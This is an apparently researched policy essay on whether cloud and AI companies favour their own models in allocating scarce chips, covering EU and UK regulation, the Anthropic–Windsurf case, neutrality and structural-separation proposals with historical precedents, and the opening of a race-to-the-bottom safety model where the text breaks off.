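The EU's Digital Markets Act covers a list of services that includes search engines, app stores, social networks and cloud computing. Its duties bind a company only after the Commission has designated it as a gatekeeper for a particular service. The usual route to designation, described in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026), requires the company to have had a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The service must also have had 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU for three years.

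The user thresholds suit an app store but fit a cloud badly. If an airline runs its booking site on Azure, Microsoft's customer is the airline, and the millions of passengers who use the site may never know that Azure is involved. Kirkwood cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies had avoided designation because they mostly contract with other companies, which makes individual users hard to count. Tyagi (2026), in *Can Europe’s Digital Markets Act and Data Act Rein in Cloud Hyperscalers?*, gives a more basic reason. The thresholds were written for platforms that bring businesses and consumers together to trade, and a cloud does not do this.

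The Commission can still designate a service that misses the thresholds if it finds that businesses depend on the service to reach customers and that its position is entrenched. It opened investigations of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure in November 2025 and designated both just over a year later, making them the first cloud services to come under the Act. According to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the two are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. Their proprietary technology makes it hard for customers to leave, and their spending on AI strengthens their position. The companies have six months to comply.

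Amazon says it will challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft has criticised the Commission for leaving out Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). Google has about 14% of the world cloud market, against 28% for Amazon and 21% for Microsoft. The Commission chose Amazon and Microsoft for their size and their customers' dependence on them, which left out Google, the one of the three with the strongest reason to favour its own AI.

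Other critics think the Commission should not have intervened in the cloud market. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, argued before the decision that it had no clear rationale, and that the Act targets American companies while sparing European ones such as SAP and Spotify.

### What a cloud gatekeeper must do

Tyagi lists ten provisions of the Act that apply to cloud services, far fewer than apply to search engines. One is Article 6(5), the ban on ranking one's own services more favourably, which the Commission used against Google Search in July 2026. Because the ban concerns what users see, it might apply to the order in which Azure's catalogue lists AI models, but not to the order in which customers receive chips.

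Article 6(2) is more useful to a rival laboratory. It forbids a gatekeeper to use non-public data that its business customers generate or provide through the service to compete with them. For example, Amazon could use Anthropic's orders to plan its data centres, but not to time the release of its next Nova model. The Commission would have to prove that Amazon used the data, but not that Anthropic lost any customers as a result.

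Two other provisions help customers leave, but neither helps much when the other clouds have no spare chips. Article 6(6) bars a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between software services on its cloud. Article 6(9) requires it to give users continuous access to their data so that they can move the data elsewhere.

Article 6(12) of the Act also requires fair and non-discriminatory access for business users, but it applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks. No provision specifies how Amazon or Microsoft must divide scarce chips between their own teams and their rivals.

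That could change. In November 2025 the Commission opened a third investigation, into whether the Act's duties suit cloud services. It has until May 2027 to finish and may then propose new duties. *Cloud Services Face Scrutiny Under the Digital Markets Act* (Kirkwood, 2025) lists the subjects as obstacles to using several clouds together, limits on customers' access to data, bundling, and unbalanced contract terms. Unbalanced terms come closest to the allocation of chips. An obvious example would be a contract that let a cloud company postpone deliveries whenever its own AI team needed more capacity. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* (Manganelli) argues for "cloud neutrality" within the existing Act.

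### Britain's cloud inquiry

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025, after a long inquiry, that competition in cloud computing was not working well. Its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) estimated these market shares for Britain and the European Economic Area in 2024.

| Company | Raw computing, storage and networking | Tools for building and running applications |
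|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year. Cloud providers charge fees to move data out, and software written for one cloud often needs work before it runs on another. Microsoft and Amazon had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital.

The £500 million a year that news reports often give as the harm is an illustration. It assumes that prices were 5% too high, which the CMA did not find. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and under that assumption the same services would have cost £10 billion in a more competitive market.

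The inquiry did find that Microsoft was using its control of ordinary software to weaken rivals in cloud computing. Many companies need products such as Windows Server and want to run them in a cloud. For some of these products, Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more than some of its own cloud customers paid. The CMA estimated the two rivals' profit margins on services that included the software, and considered them consistent with partial foreclosure. A shortage could not explain the higher price, because Microsoft can issue another licence at almost no cost. The finding does not show how Microsoft divides chips.

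The CMA examined whether demand for AI chips was changing competition in ordinary cloud services and concluded that it had had little effect so far. Few customers rented AI chips, and most of those who did were AI developers. Before the final decision, the GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK* had criticised the CMA for overlooking AI chips. The final decision partly addresses that criticism, but the CMA's question did not cover how cloud providers treat rival AI developers.

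The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services. A company with that status must follow rules the CMA writes specifically for it, as Google now does in search. In March 2026 the board decided not to open those investigations for now. Instead, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), it accepted commitments from Amazon and Microsoft. They agreed to drop the data fees for British customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. They also promised to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

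These promises are not binding (Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*). The London law firm Macfarlanes describes the board's choice as a surprise and expects it to raise doubts about whether the CMA is using its new powers enough (*CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*). By October the CMA had concluded that the two companies could do more. In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on the systems that control who can log in to what, and on Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running software across many machines (CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026)).

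The CMA opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software in May 2026, and in October it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status for that software. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). The resulting rules might require Microsoft to let other companies' AI assistants work inside Office as well as Copilot does, but they would not affect who gets Azure's chips.

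So neither regime covers the allocation of scarce chips. The EU has designated two clouds, but the fixed list of duties that applies to them doesn't include allocation. The CMA could write a rule on allocation for a cloud company with strategic market status, but no cloud company has that status.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Anthropic is the supplier in the best-documented case of a company withholding AI from a competitor. Windsurf makes a coding assistant that runs on other companies' models, and it used a version of Claude by default. By April 2025 it was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion, and in early May the press reported that they had a deal. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) recounts that less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end the company's direct access to some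 Claude models.

Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". A shortage can explain why some customer lost capacity, but of the two reasons, only Kaplan's explains why that customer was Windsurf. Ramzanali and Rajan point to another possible motive: Windsurf competed with Anthropic's own Claude Code.

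Some of Windsurf's users left for other coding tools. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company. By November 2025 Windsurf's default model was again based on Claude. This change fits Kaplan's explanation, although Anthropic may also have had more capacity by then.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which makes Grok, from using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool. This time Cursor, Anthropic's direct customer, kept its access. The news report that Ramzanali and Rajan cite describes the block as part of a wider crackdown on rivals and outside tools that used Claude without authorisation.

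Blocking xAI singles out a competitor, but stopping an unauthorised tool may just enforce Anthropic's prices. If the tool could have bought the same access on the terms open to everyone, Anthropic was asking it to pay what others pay. Outside tools had a reason to complain if only Claude Code could get Claude at the lower price.

### Two proposals for neutral AI

Ramzanali and Rajan, writing for a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, want Congress to require neutrality from AI developers. They base their proposal on net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not slow down websites that compete with its own services.

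The rule would apply to companies of any size that sell API access to a foundation model, a large model that others can build products on. An API lets one company's software send requests to another's. The rule could also cover developers of open models whose licences let them choose between customers. It would not apply to renting out chips, although Ramzanali and Rajan say that some of their reasoning carries over. Anthropic would therefore have to treat Windsurf neutrally, but the rule would not require the same of Google when it rents TPUs to Anthropic.

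A company covered by the rule could not treat "similarly situated" users differently in access, speed, price or quality without good reason. Those users include its own applications and those of companies it has a stake in. OpenAI's investment fund, for instance, has put money into Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. OpenAI could still charge double for a faster service, as long as Harvey's competitors could buy it on the same terms. Developers also could not penalise customers for switching or for using several models.

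The exceptions cover unlawful activity, hostile countries' AI projects, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. A developer could refuse service on safety grounds only under one of these exceptions.

The effect of a nondiscrimination rule depends on which customers count as similarly situated. Ramzanali and Rajan write that Anthropic could not have restricted Windsurf under their rule, so they evidently do not regard a takeover by OpenAI as a relevant difference. Anthropic would probably disagree, since OpenAI would have owned Windsurf and collected whatever it earned from Claude. A statute would have to settle whether a developer may refuse a customer because of who owns it. If it allowed this, the rule would not protect the customers that a developer most wants to turn away.

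Ramzanali and Rajan consider four ways to enforce neutrality and prefer a new law. The Federal Trade Commission could write a rule under its existing powers, but opponents would certainly sue. Antitrust lawsuits could impose neutrality, but slowly and on one developer at a time. Voluntary promises tend to be weak because companies have little reason to make or police them.

Sceptics reply that no developer stays ahead long enough to abuse its position. According to the investment firm Menlo Ventures, OpenAI received half of what businesses spent on access to models at the end of 2023, but by 2025 Anthropic led with 40% and OpenAI had 27%. Ramzanali and Rajan call this a possible "serial monopoly", in which each leader can do lasting damage during its months in the lead. The Windsurf case supports them, because a start-up with five days to replace its main model gains nothing from the prospect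 of a different leader next year.

Besanson and Celani's alternative, which they call Neutral Inference, would apply to fewer companies and check them more closely.

| | Vanderbilt proposal | Neutral Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any company that sells access to a foundation model | Only companies that many products depend on, that perform clearly better than the alternatives, and that compete with their own customers |
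| Main duty | No unjust differences in access, speed, price or quality | No materially better service for the company's own products, after allowing for cost and risk |
| Choices made by AI agents | No separate duty | Records of which outside tools a model could use and which it picked |
| Enforcement | A new law, with transparency requirements | Regular audits, quick interim orders, and fines tied to inference revenue |

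The duty to keep records addresses favoritism in the model's choices, which equal speed would not prevent. When a user asks an AI agent to book a hotel, the model might always choose a booking service that its developer owns or has a deal with. This is much like what Google did with its shopping box, except that the user may never see the alternatives. Besanson and Celani would have auditors check whether commercial relationships had influenced the choice.

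Applying the rules only to gatekeepers spares small developers the cost of audits, but deciding which companies are gatekeepers takes time. The EU needed more than a year to decide on AWS and Azure, while Windsurf had five days' notice before Anthropic cut its access to Claude. Anthropic might not have qualified as a gatekeeper in 2025 if customers could have switched to another model without much extra work or loss of quality.

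### Who goes without

Ramzanali and Rajan trace neutrality back to English inns, which courts have required to treat travellers alike since at least the fourteenth century. Equal treatment is harder to define when an inn has more travellers than rooms.

A hypothetical cloud company has 100 units of computing to allocate during a shortage. Its own AI team wants 60, Lab A wants 60, and Lab B, a start-up, wants 30, or 150 in total. If the company serves its own team first, as Microsoft and Google say they do, and splits the rest in proportion to orders, its team gets 60, Lab A gets 27 and Lab B gets 13. The table shows the allocations under four other rules, in the order own team, Lab A, Lab B.

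| Rule | Intended result | How the supplier could evade it | Result after evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal terms, with the same cap for all | 35, 35, 30 | Require a five-year commitment | 50, 50, 0 |
| Pro-rata shares | 40, 40, 20 | Double its own team's order | 57, 29, 14 |
| Auction | 40, 60, 0 | Have its own team outbid Lab A | 60, 40, 0 |
| First-come contracts | 10, 60, 30 | Sign its own team up first | 60, 10, 30 |

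Equal terms fix the price and quality but not the quantity, so the supplier must also ration. A cap of 35 for everyone uses up all 100 units, because Lab B wants only 30. The supplier can then add a condition that applies to everyone but that only some can meet, such as a promise to pay for five years. Lab B cannot make that promise, so its 30 units go to the other two. This evasion is hard to prove because the supplier might well want long commitments for legitimate reasons.

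With pro-rata shares, everyone gets two thirds of what they asked for, but a larger order brings a larger share. If the supplier's team asks for 120 units instead of 60, the result is almost the same as if it had gone first. The laboratories can exaggerate too, unless they have to pay for whatever they order. That requirement does not restrain the supplier's team, because its payments stay inside the company.

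An auction sells the chips to the highest bidders. If Lab A values a unit at $12, the supplier's team at $10 and Lab B at $8, Lab A gets all 60 units it wants and the team gets the other 40. Everyone pays the highest losing bid, which is the $10 that the team offered for the 20 units it did not get. But the supplier is bidding in its own auction. If its team bids $13, the team gets 60 units and Lab A gets only 40. If the team bids $11.90, Lab A still gets 60 units but pays $714 instead of $600. Lab B gets nothing even when everyone bids honestly.

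Under first-come contracts, the intended result depends on Lab B signing first, then Lab A, then the supplier's own team. But the supplier decides when to build and when to start taking orders, so its team can always sign first.

A narrower rule would let the supplier keep as many chips as it wants but require it to treat outside customers alike, so it could not single out a rival. Lab A and Lab B would share 40 units on the same terms as a bank or a hospital. Investigators could check compliance by comparing outside contracts, without judging what the supplier's own team needs. The supplier could still label more chips as its own, but it would lose the rent on all of them. The rule would be modest, and Lab A would still get less than half of its order.

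### Objections and replies

Companies might build fewer data centres if they had to share them. For example, a company would build a data centre that costs $10 billion over its life and brings in $9.5 billion in rent if first claim on the chips were worth another $1 billion to its own AI team. If a neutrality rule removed that advantage, the company wouldn't build it, and its rivals would lose the capacity too. CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels* raises a related worry about Europe, where the Digital Markets Act overlaps with the Data Act, a separate EU law on switching between clouds. The resulting uncertainty could slow the construction of data centres.

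The reply is that these neutrality rules limit favouritism, not prices. In a severe shortage, rents are high enough for a data centre to pay for itself without giving its owner's models any advantage. Laboratories may also invest more in their own products if they trust their supplier. The objection is stronger when chips are plentiful and rents are low, but suppliers then have less reason to turn customers away, so the rule matters less. Lawmakers could also exempt new data centres for a few years, but the large clouds are growing so fast that the exemption might cover most of their chips.

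It is also hard to measure whether two customers get the same quality. A company's own application may respond faster simply because it runs in the same building as the model. Besanson and Celani accept this as legitimate, and would compare only requests of the same kind, from the same region and at the same level of service. But a careful supplier could keep its rivals 14% slower indefinitely without reaching their 15% trigger. An auditor would therefore have to treat the trigger as a reason to look more closely, and not assume that smaller gaps are acceptable.

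Some measurements are simpler for rented chips, because delivery dates, outage hours and repair times are easy to record. Different generations of chips and the networks that connect them are harder to compare, so a rule would have to allow for the differences or let customers choose which chips and networks they want.

The last objection is that a price means little when a company pays it to itself. For example, a supplier might charge everyone, including its own AI business, $10 for a unit of computing that costs $4 to provide. If its AI product brings in $8 per unit, the product loses $2 on paper, but the company as a whole makes $4. A rival with an equally good product pays the same $10 to another company, so it really loses $2 per unit and goes out of business.

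Regulators can test for this by asking whether the supplier's product would make money if it paid the same price as rivals. Here it would lose $2 a unit. But AI companies often run new products at a loss to attract users, as Microsoft's falling margins on GitHub Copilot suggest, so failing the test for a year would prove little. The test is more informative during a shortage. If another customer would have paid $10 for the same unit, the company made $4 when it could have made $6, and investigators could ask what it expected to gain in return. They would need a reliable market price. The CMA could compare what Microsoft charged rivals and its own customers for Windows Server because everyone buys much the same licence. Chip prices are harder to compare because large contracts are confidential and differ in length, volume and type of chip.

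## Separating infrastructure from models: what earlier break-ups show

Separation rules require different accounts, managers or owners for a company's infrastructure and its AI business, instead of regulating how the company treats its rivals. The economist Martin Cave's *Six degrees of separation* (2006) set out six steps for telephone companies, between separate accounts and separate ownership. The table adapts the main ones to a cloud company that also builds AI models.

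| Step | What changes | What it newly stops, if it works | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | The cloud unit records its costs and what it charges the AI team | Hidden discounts for the AI team | Let the same managers decide who gets chips |
| Functional separation | The cloud unit has its own managers, bonuses and information barriers | AI managers seeing rivals' orders or jumping the queue | Set the cloud unit's budget and decide what it builds |
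| Legal separation | The cloud unit becomes a company with its own board | Informal interference in the cloud's decisions | Collect the profits of both companies |
| Independent operator | An outside body allocates capacity that the company still owns | The owner choosing who goes first | Decide how much to build |
| Separate ownership | Different shareholders own the cloud and the models | Profiting from a rival's losses through the company's own model | Favour one customer through a contract or a shareholding |

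Suppose that delivering chips late to a rival AI developer would cost Google's cloud unit $100 million and earn Gemini $150 million. Separate accounts would only record the loss. Under functional separation, a cloud manager whose bonus depended on the cloud's profit would object, but Google's chief executive could overrule the manager. A separate board would make it harder to overrule the manager, although Google's shareholders would still gain $50 million from the delay. If the cloud had different shareholders, they would lose $100 million without sharing in Gemini's gain.

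### The telephone network

Before 1984, AT&T owned most of America's local telephone lines and the main long-distance network. Companies that sold computing services over those lines feared that telephone companies would favour their own computing services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) dealt with this in a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries. In 1971 it let telephone companies sell data processing only through a separate subsidiary, and in 1980 it set similar conditions for AT&T's more advanced services. In 1986 it decided that non-discrimination duties could replace the subsidiary requirement. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 1990 because the FCC had not adequately justified the change.

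By the late 1990s, thousands of internet providers reached customers over telephone lines. The Computer Inquiries probably helped, but so did an FCC policy that exempted those providers from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid.

AT&T had to connect long-distance rivals such as MCI to its local lines, but it gave them worse connections than its own. MCI's customers typically had to dial a local number and a code before the number they wanted, while AT&T's customers dialled only the number. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and the settlement took effect in January 1984. Seven new regional companies took over the local lines, while AT&T kept long distance and equipment manufacturing. The settlement barred the regional companies from most long-distance business and required them to give every carrier equal connections.

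AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 55% ten years later. MCI and Sprint built national fibre-optic networks. Long-distance prices also fell sharply, but the break-up had less to do with that. The FCC had cut the fees that long-distance carriers paid to local companies and moved part of the cost to customers' monthly bills. William Taylor and Lester Taylor calculated in 1993 that the lower fees could explain the whole fall in AT&T's prices.

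Critics had worried that breaking up AT&T would damage its research laboratory, Bell Labs. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% after the break-up, and that companies outside the old Bell System drove the increase. For AI, this suggests that outsiders' research can make up for what an integrated laboratory loses. Patent counts are an imperfect measure, though, because one great invention can be worth more than hundreds of small ones.

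The separation did not last. In 1996 Congress let the regional companies back into long distance if they opened their local networks to competitors, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T.

### Electricity transmission

Power lines, like data centres, often run short of capacity, which makes them a closer comparison than telephone lines. In the 1990s many American utilities owned both power stations and the lines that competing generators needed to reach customers. In April 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 888, which made utilities offer rivals access to those lines on published terms and use the same terms for their own wholesale trades. A companion order made utilities separate the employees who ran the lines from those who traded power. FERC decided against making utilities sell their lines.

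Each utility still calculated how much spare capacity its own lines had. For example, a utility with a line that can carry 1,000 megawatts might forecast that its own customers will need 700, keep 100 as a safety margin and offer 200 to other generators. If it raises the forecast to 850, the other generators get 50 on the same published terms. Proving favouritism would mean proving that an engineer's forecast was dishonest. A cloud company that sets aside chips for its own AI team before offering the rest to customers has the same kind of discretion.

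FERC concluded in December 1999 that utilities still had opportunities to discriminate, and it encouraged them to hand control of their lines to independent regional operators. Many did, but others kept control, especially in the South-East and much of the West. In 2007, FERC was still tightening the rules for calculating spare capacity.

Steve Cicala's *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (2022), the best measurement of what changed, compares regions that adopted organised power markets at different times between 1999 and 2012. The markets cut the cost of generating electricity by about 5%, mostly because cheaper power stations replaced more expensive ones, and trade between areas rose by 25%. These gains came from both the operators' independence and a new way of choosing which power stations to run, so they overstate the effect of independence alone.

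Independent generators' share of American electricity grew substantially in the decade after Order 888, partly because utilities sold them existing power stations. Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal found that prices rose in deregulated states even though costs fell, because generators charged larger markups. Independent operation of the grid did not lead to enough new transmission lines, and in 2005 Congress told FERC to offer investors better returns on them.

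### Openreach

BT owned the telephone lines to most British homes and also sold broadband over them. Rivals complained that they got slower service and worse ordering systems than BT's own retail business. In 2005, to avoid an inquiry that could have led to a break-up, BT promised the communications regulator, Ofcom, to put the lines into a functionally separate unit. The unit, Openreach, opened in January 2006 with its own management and bonuses tied to its own results. For its main products, it had to give rivals the same prices, delivery times and ordering systems as BT's retail business.

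The number of lines on which rivals used their own equipment rose from fewer than 300,000 in early 2006 to more than 5 million three years later. Ofcom had also cut the rental price, so the separation of Openreach does not account for the whole increase. Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven later compared areas that rivals had entered with areas they had not. They found that entry made broadband faster but, once the market had matured, did not increase the number of households that had it. It is hard to judge the effect of the separation from retail prices, because Ofcom regulated the main wholesale charges throughout.

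BT still controlled Openreach's budget and strategy. Ofcom concluded in 2016 that this let BT favour its own retail business when deciding where and how to invest, and that rivals had too little say in those decisions. Equal access to copper lines did not help a rival that wanted BT to build fibre.

Openreach also improperly reduced the compensation it paid other companies for installing business lines late, and in 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million for this. Openreach had extended deadlines by assuming that the customers agreed. It expected to pay those companies about £300 million in compensation. A laboratory whose contract penalises late delivery of chips would need to check who can extend the deadline.

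In 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with a mostly independent board and its own staff, but BT kept the shares and control of the overall budget. Full-fibre broadband was available to about 3% of British homes and businesses that year and to 69% of homes by 2024. By then many new companies were building competing networks, often using BT's ducts and poles, and Ofcom had promised to leave prices for the fastest fibre services uncapped for years. Competition and the prospect of higher returns may therefore explain more of the new fibre than Openreach's board does.

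### Where to divide an AI company

*The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) argues for reviving this kind of remedy for digital platforms that compete with businesses that depend on them. Khan, who later led the Federal Trade Commission, writes that past separations in the United States had several aims, including fair competition, systems that survive failures, varied media, and rules that officials can administer. The last aim suits computing well, because an official can look up who owns a data centre much more easily than judge whether a team needed 60,000 chips in March. But supervision continued after the telephone break-up, when a federal judge spent 12 years deciding which businesses the regional companies could enter.

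Narechania and Sitaraman have applied the idea to AI. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that a few companies dominate the industry, both within several layers and across them. Their earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), combines separation with non-discrimination rules, interoperability and public options, which are government-provided alternatives to private services. A public cloud could help a small laboratory during a shortage by adding chips, which separation would not do because it changes only who owns the data centres.

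Vipra and Korinek would use break-ups only if merger control and other measures fail. One of their options would stop investors in frontier developers from also investing in computing power or search. Amazon and Google would then have to choose between their clouds and their Anthropic shares. Von Thun and Hanley (2024), in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, would start with non-discrimination duties for dominant suppliers of computing power and add separation where necessary. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several possible ways to separate these businesses, including keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers.

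The most direct US proposal of 2026 came from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters. Under her National AI Charter Act, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026) compares the plan to national bank charters. AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, according to *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The plan would also ban overlapping boards, shareholdings between companies and exclusive bundles. On 1 December, Jayapal confirmed that Amazon would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure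 and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

Jayapal has published a framework, not a bill, and Broadband Breakfast points out that it does not define an AI company. SpaceX would presumably have to sell either Grok or Colossus. The effect on Anthropic is less clear, since it is leasing data centres to rent less from its competitors. If a long lease counted as ownership, Anthropic would have to go back to relying on cloud providers, although by then those providers would have no models of their own.

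A draft bill on Senator Bernie Sanders's website, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, also requires "structural separation" but divides companies in a different place. A company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI could not conduct other kinds of business. The bill's definition of AI business includes data centres, chips and large models. Google would have to separate its AI from search and advertising but could keep TPUs and Gemini together, so it would still have the same reason to favour Gemini. The bill gives existing companies 90 days to separate, whereas AT&T had almost two years between announcing its settlement and completing the break-up.

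The bill would also give a public fund half the shares in every such company. The fund would own half of both Google's AI business and Anthropic, so it would gain little if one took customers from the other. But the private shareholders who owned the rest of Google's AI business would still gain if it took customers from Anthropic. The bill directs the fund to promote fair competition and forbids it to use its votes to coordinate competitors.

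Jayapal's plan, like some of the others, draws on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking, largely to protect the financial system from risky investments. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI" as one of the reforms to follow a financial crash. Such a law might target links between businesses like Google's guarantees of other companies' rent. But a rule designed to contain losses might do little to prevent favouritism, and vice versa.

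### Separating Google's cloud from DeepMind

If a court ordered Google to separate its cloud and TPU business from DeepMind, the simplest division would give the new cloud company the data centres, the installed chips and the TPU designs. DeepMind would keep Gemini and, like Anthropic, rent the computing power it needed. The court could instead let DeepMind keep the chips that already run Gemini, but DeepMind would become an integrated supplier again if it later rented out spare capacity.

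Search would be harder to place because it uses Gemini for AI Overviews and its profits help fund both DeepMind's research and new data centres. If search stayed with DeepMind, the cloud company would have to borrow more on its own credit. An extra percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt would cost it $1 billion a year. If search became a third company, as Jayapal's plan would require, DeepMind would also need outside investors.

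**Buying capacity.** A separate DeepMind would have to compete for Google's chips and pay for them under contract, with no first claim on them. In the earlier auction example, the supplier's own team could outbid Lab A for units it valued at only $10 each, because the company was paying itself. If a separate DeepMind did the same, it would pay Lab A's bid of $12 for each of 60 units and lose $120. It would still get the chips whenever they were worth more to it than to anyone else.

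An AI laboratory separated from its computing provider would probably want long contracts for computing power. California's electricity market shows the risk of relying on short ones. The state's big utilities sold most of their gas-fired power stations in the late 1990s and bought much of their electricity on daily markets. When power ran short in 2000, wholesale prices rose sharply while the state capped what two of the utilities could charge customers. The largest, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy in 2001. An AI laboratory that had to buy all its computing power month by month could face a similar problem, since it cannot always raise its own prices quickly.

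The terms of the separation could give DeepMind much the same priority as before. Suppose the cloud company starts with 100 units of computing capacity, doubles its capacity every year, and has a ten-year contract to supply DeepMind. If the contract is for a fixed 60 units, it would cover 30% of capacity after one year and 15% after two. If it is for 60% of all capacity, DeepMind's competitors would be no better off than they are now. A right to buy new chips before anyone else would have the same effect. A court that wanted to end the old priority could therefore allow a long contract for a fixed quantity but ban percentage shares and rights to buy first.

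Even then, rivals would not benefit immediately. Google commits its capacity so far ahead that a separation in 2027 might not change who gets most of the new chips until about 2029.

**The Anthropic shares.** The cloud company would no longer profit when Claude's customers moved to Gemini, so the diversion ratio in the incentive test, *a*, would be zero. But if it kept Google's 13.4% of Anthropic, it would have a reason to favour Anthropic over DeepMind. If a block of chips raised Anthropic's value by $1 billion, the cloud company's shares would gain $134 million, and DeepMind would have to offer that much more than Anthropic to get the chips. The court would have to make the cloud company sell the shares or transfer them to investors with no say over its chips.

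Google plans its chips and models together. DeepMind's researchers can tell TPU designers years ahead how much memory a future model may need, and the designers can tell the researchers which calculations will run fastest. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, had found a way to schedule work that recovered about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It had also suggested an improvement to a circuit in a future TPU.

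Separate companies can do some of this under contract, as cloud companies and their AI partners already have. But every exchange would need terms on confidentiality and ownership of the result. DeepMind might hesitate to describe a model three years before its release to a supplier that also serves Anthropic and OpenAI. Although the supplier would have no model of its own, its engineers could accidentally reveal DeepMind's plans. However, an independent TPU company would earn more by making its chips work well for every laboratory.

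### Coordination or the freedom to switch

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* analyses a similar trade-off. In its model, a company builds an application on one developer's AI model and can later switch to a newcomer's. Experience with the first AI model lowers the company's cost of adapting it further, and *k* measures by how much. If the company merges with the first developer, the application has to keep using that developer's model.

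In the paper's illustrative example, each unit of use earns the application company 5, but a high licence fee takes 2.5 of that. A merger removes the fee, which doubles the return on adapting the model. If the developer shares its technical resources fully with or without the merger, the company's effort in the first period doubles from 3.125 to 6.25. In the second period, the merged firm's effort is 6.25 × (1 + 6.25*k*). It stays at 6.25 if experience does not help at all (*k* = 0) and rises to about 10.2 if *k* is 0.1.

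When *k* is small, the merger can leave both the firms and their customers worse off, because losing the chance to switch can outweigh the benefit of removing the fee. Both gain when *k* is large enough, but the firms may start to gain at a different value of *k* than their customers do, so Google's wish to keep DeepMind would not prove that Gemini's users benefit.

The model does not cover chips, but the comparison is useful. A separate DeepMind would pay a margin on TPUs and could move to Nvidia's chips if they became a better choice. DeepMind's engineers have spent years writing software for TPUs, so *k* is probably large for them, which favours keeping the businesses together. That experience would be a weaker argument against separation if much of it carried over to other chips.

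Google is also freer to switch suppliers than the merged firm in the paper's main model, because it could run some of DeepMind's work on Nvidia's chips without any separation. In an extension of the model, letting the merged firm use the newcomer for some of its work reduces the harm from a merger or increases the benefit. Separation would therefore give DeepMind less new freedom than the main model suggests.

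The paper also leaves out rival laboratories that need the same scarce input, so it cannot show what Anthropic would gain if DeepMind lost its priority access to chips. Separation could make Gemini slightly worse and still increase competition, if the chips DeepMind lost went to other laboratories and improved their models by more than Gemini declined.

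## What these rules would do to safety

Giving DeepMind stronger rivals might lead developers to rush frontier models, but separation might free a cautious laboratory from depending on its competitors. The rules could also change who checks large training runs and whether developers can agree to slow down.

### More contenders, or closer ones

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

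Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *z*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus *z*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *z* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

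Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers *z* by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *ez*, so the expected gain is *d* × *ez*/*µ*. With *n* teams, the cost is *d*/*n*, because the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway and its AI is now slightly more dangerous. Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

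*z* = *µ*/(*en*)

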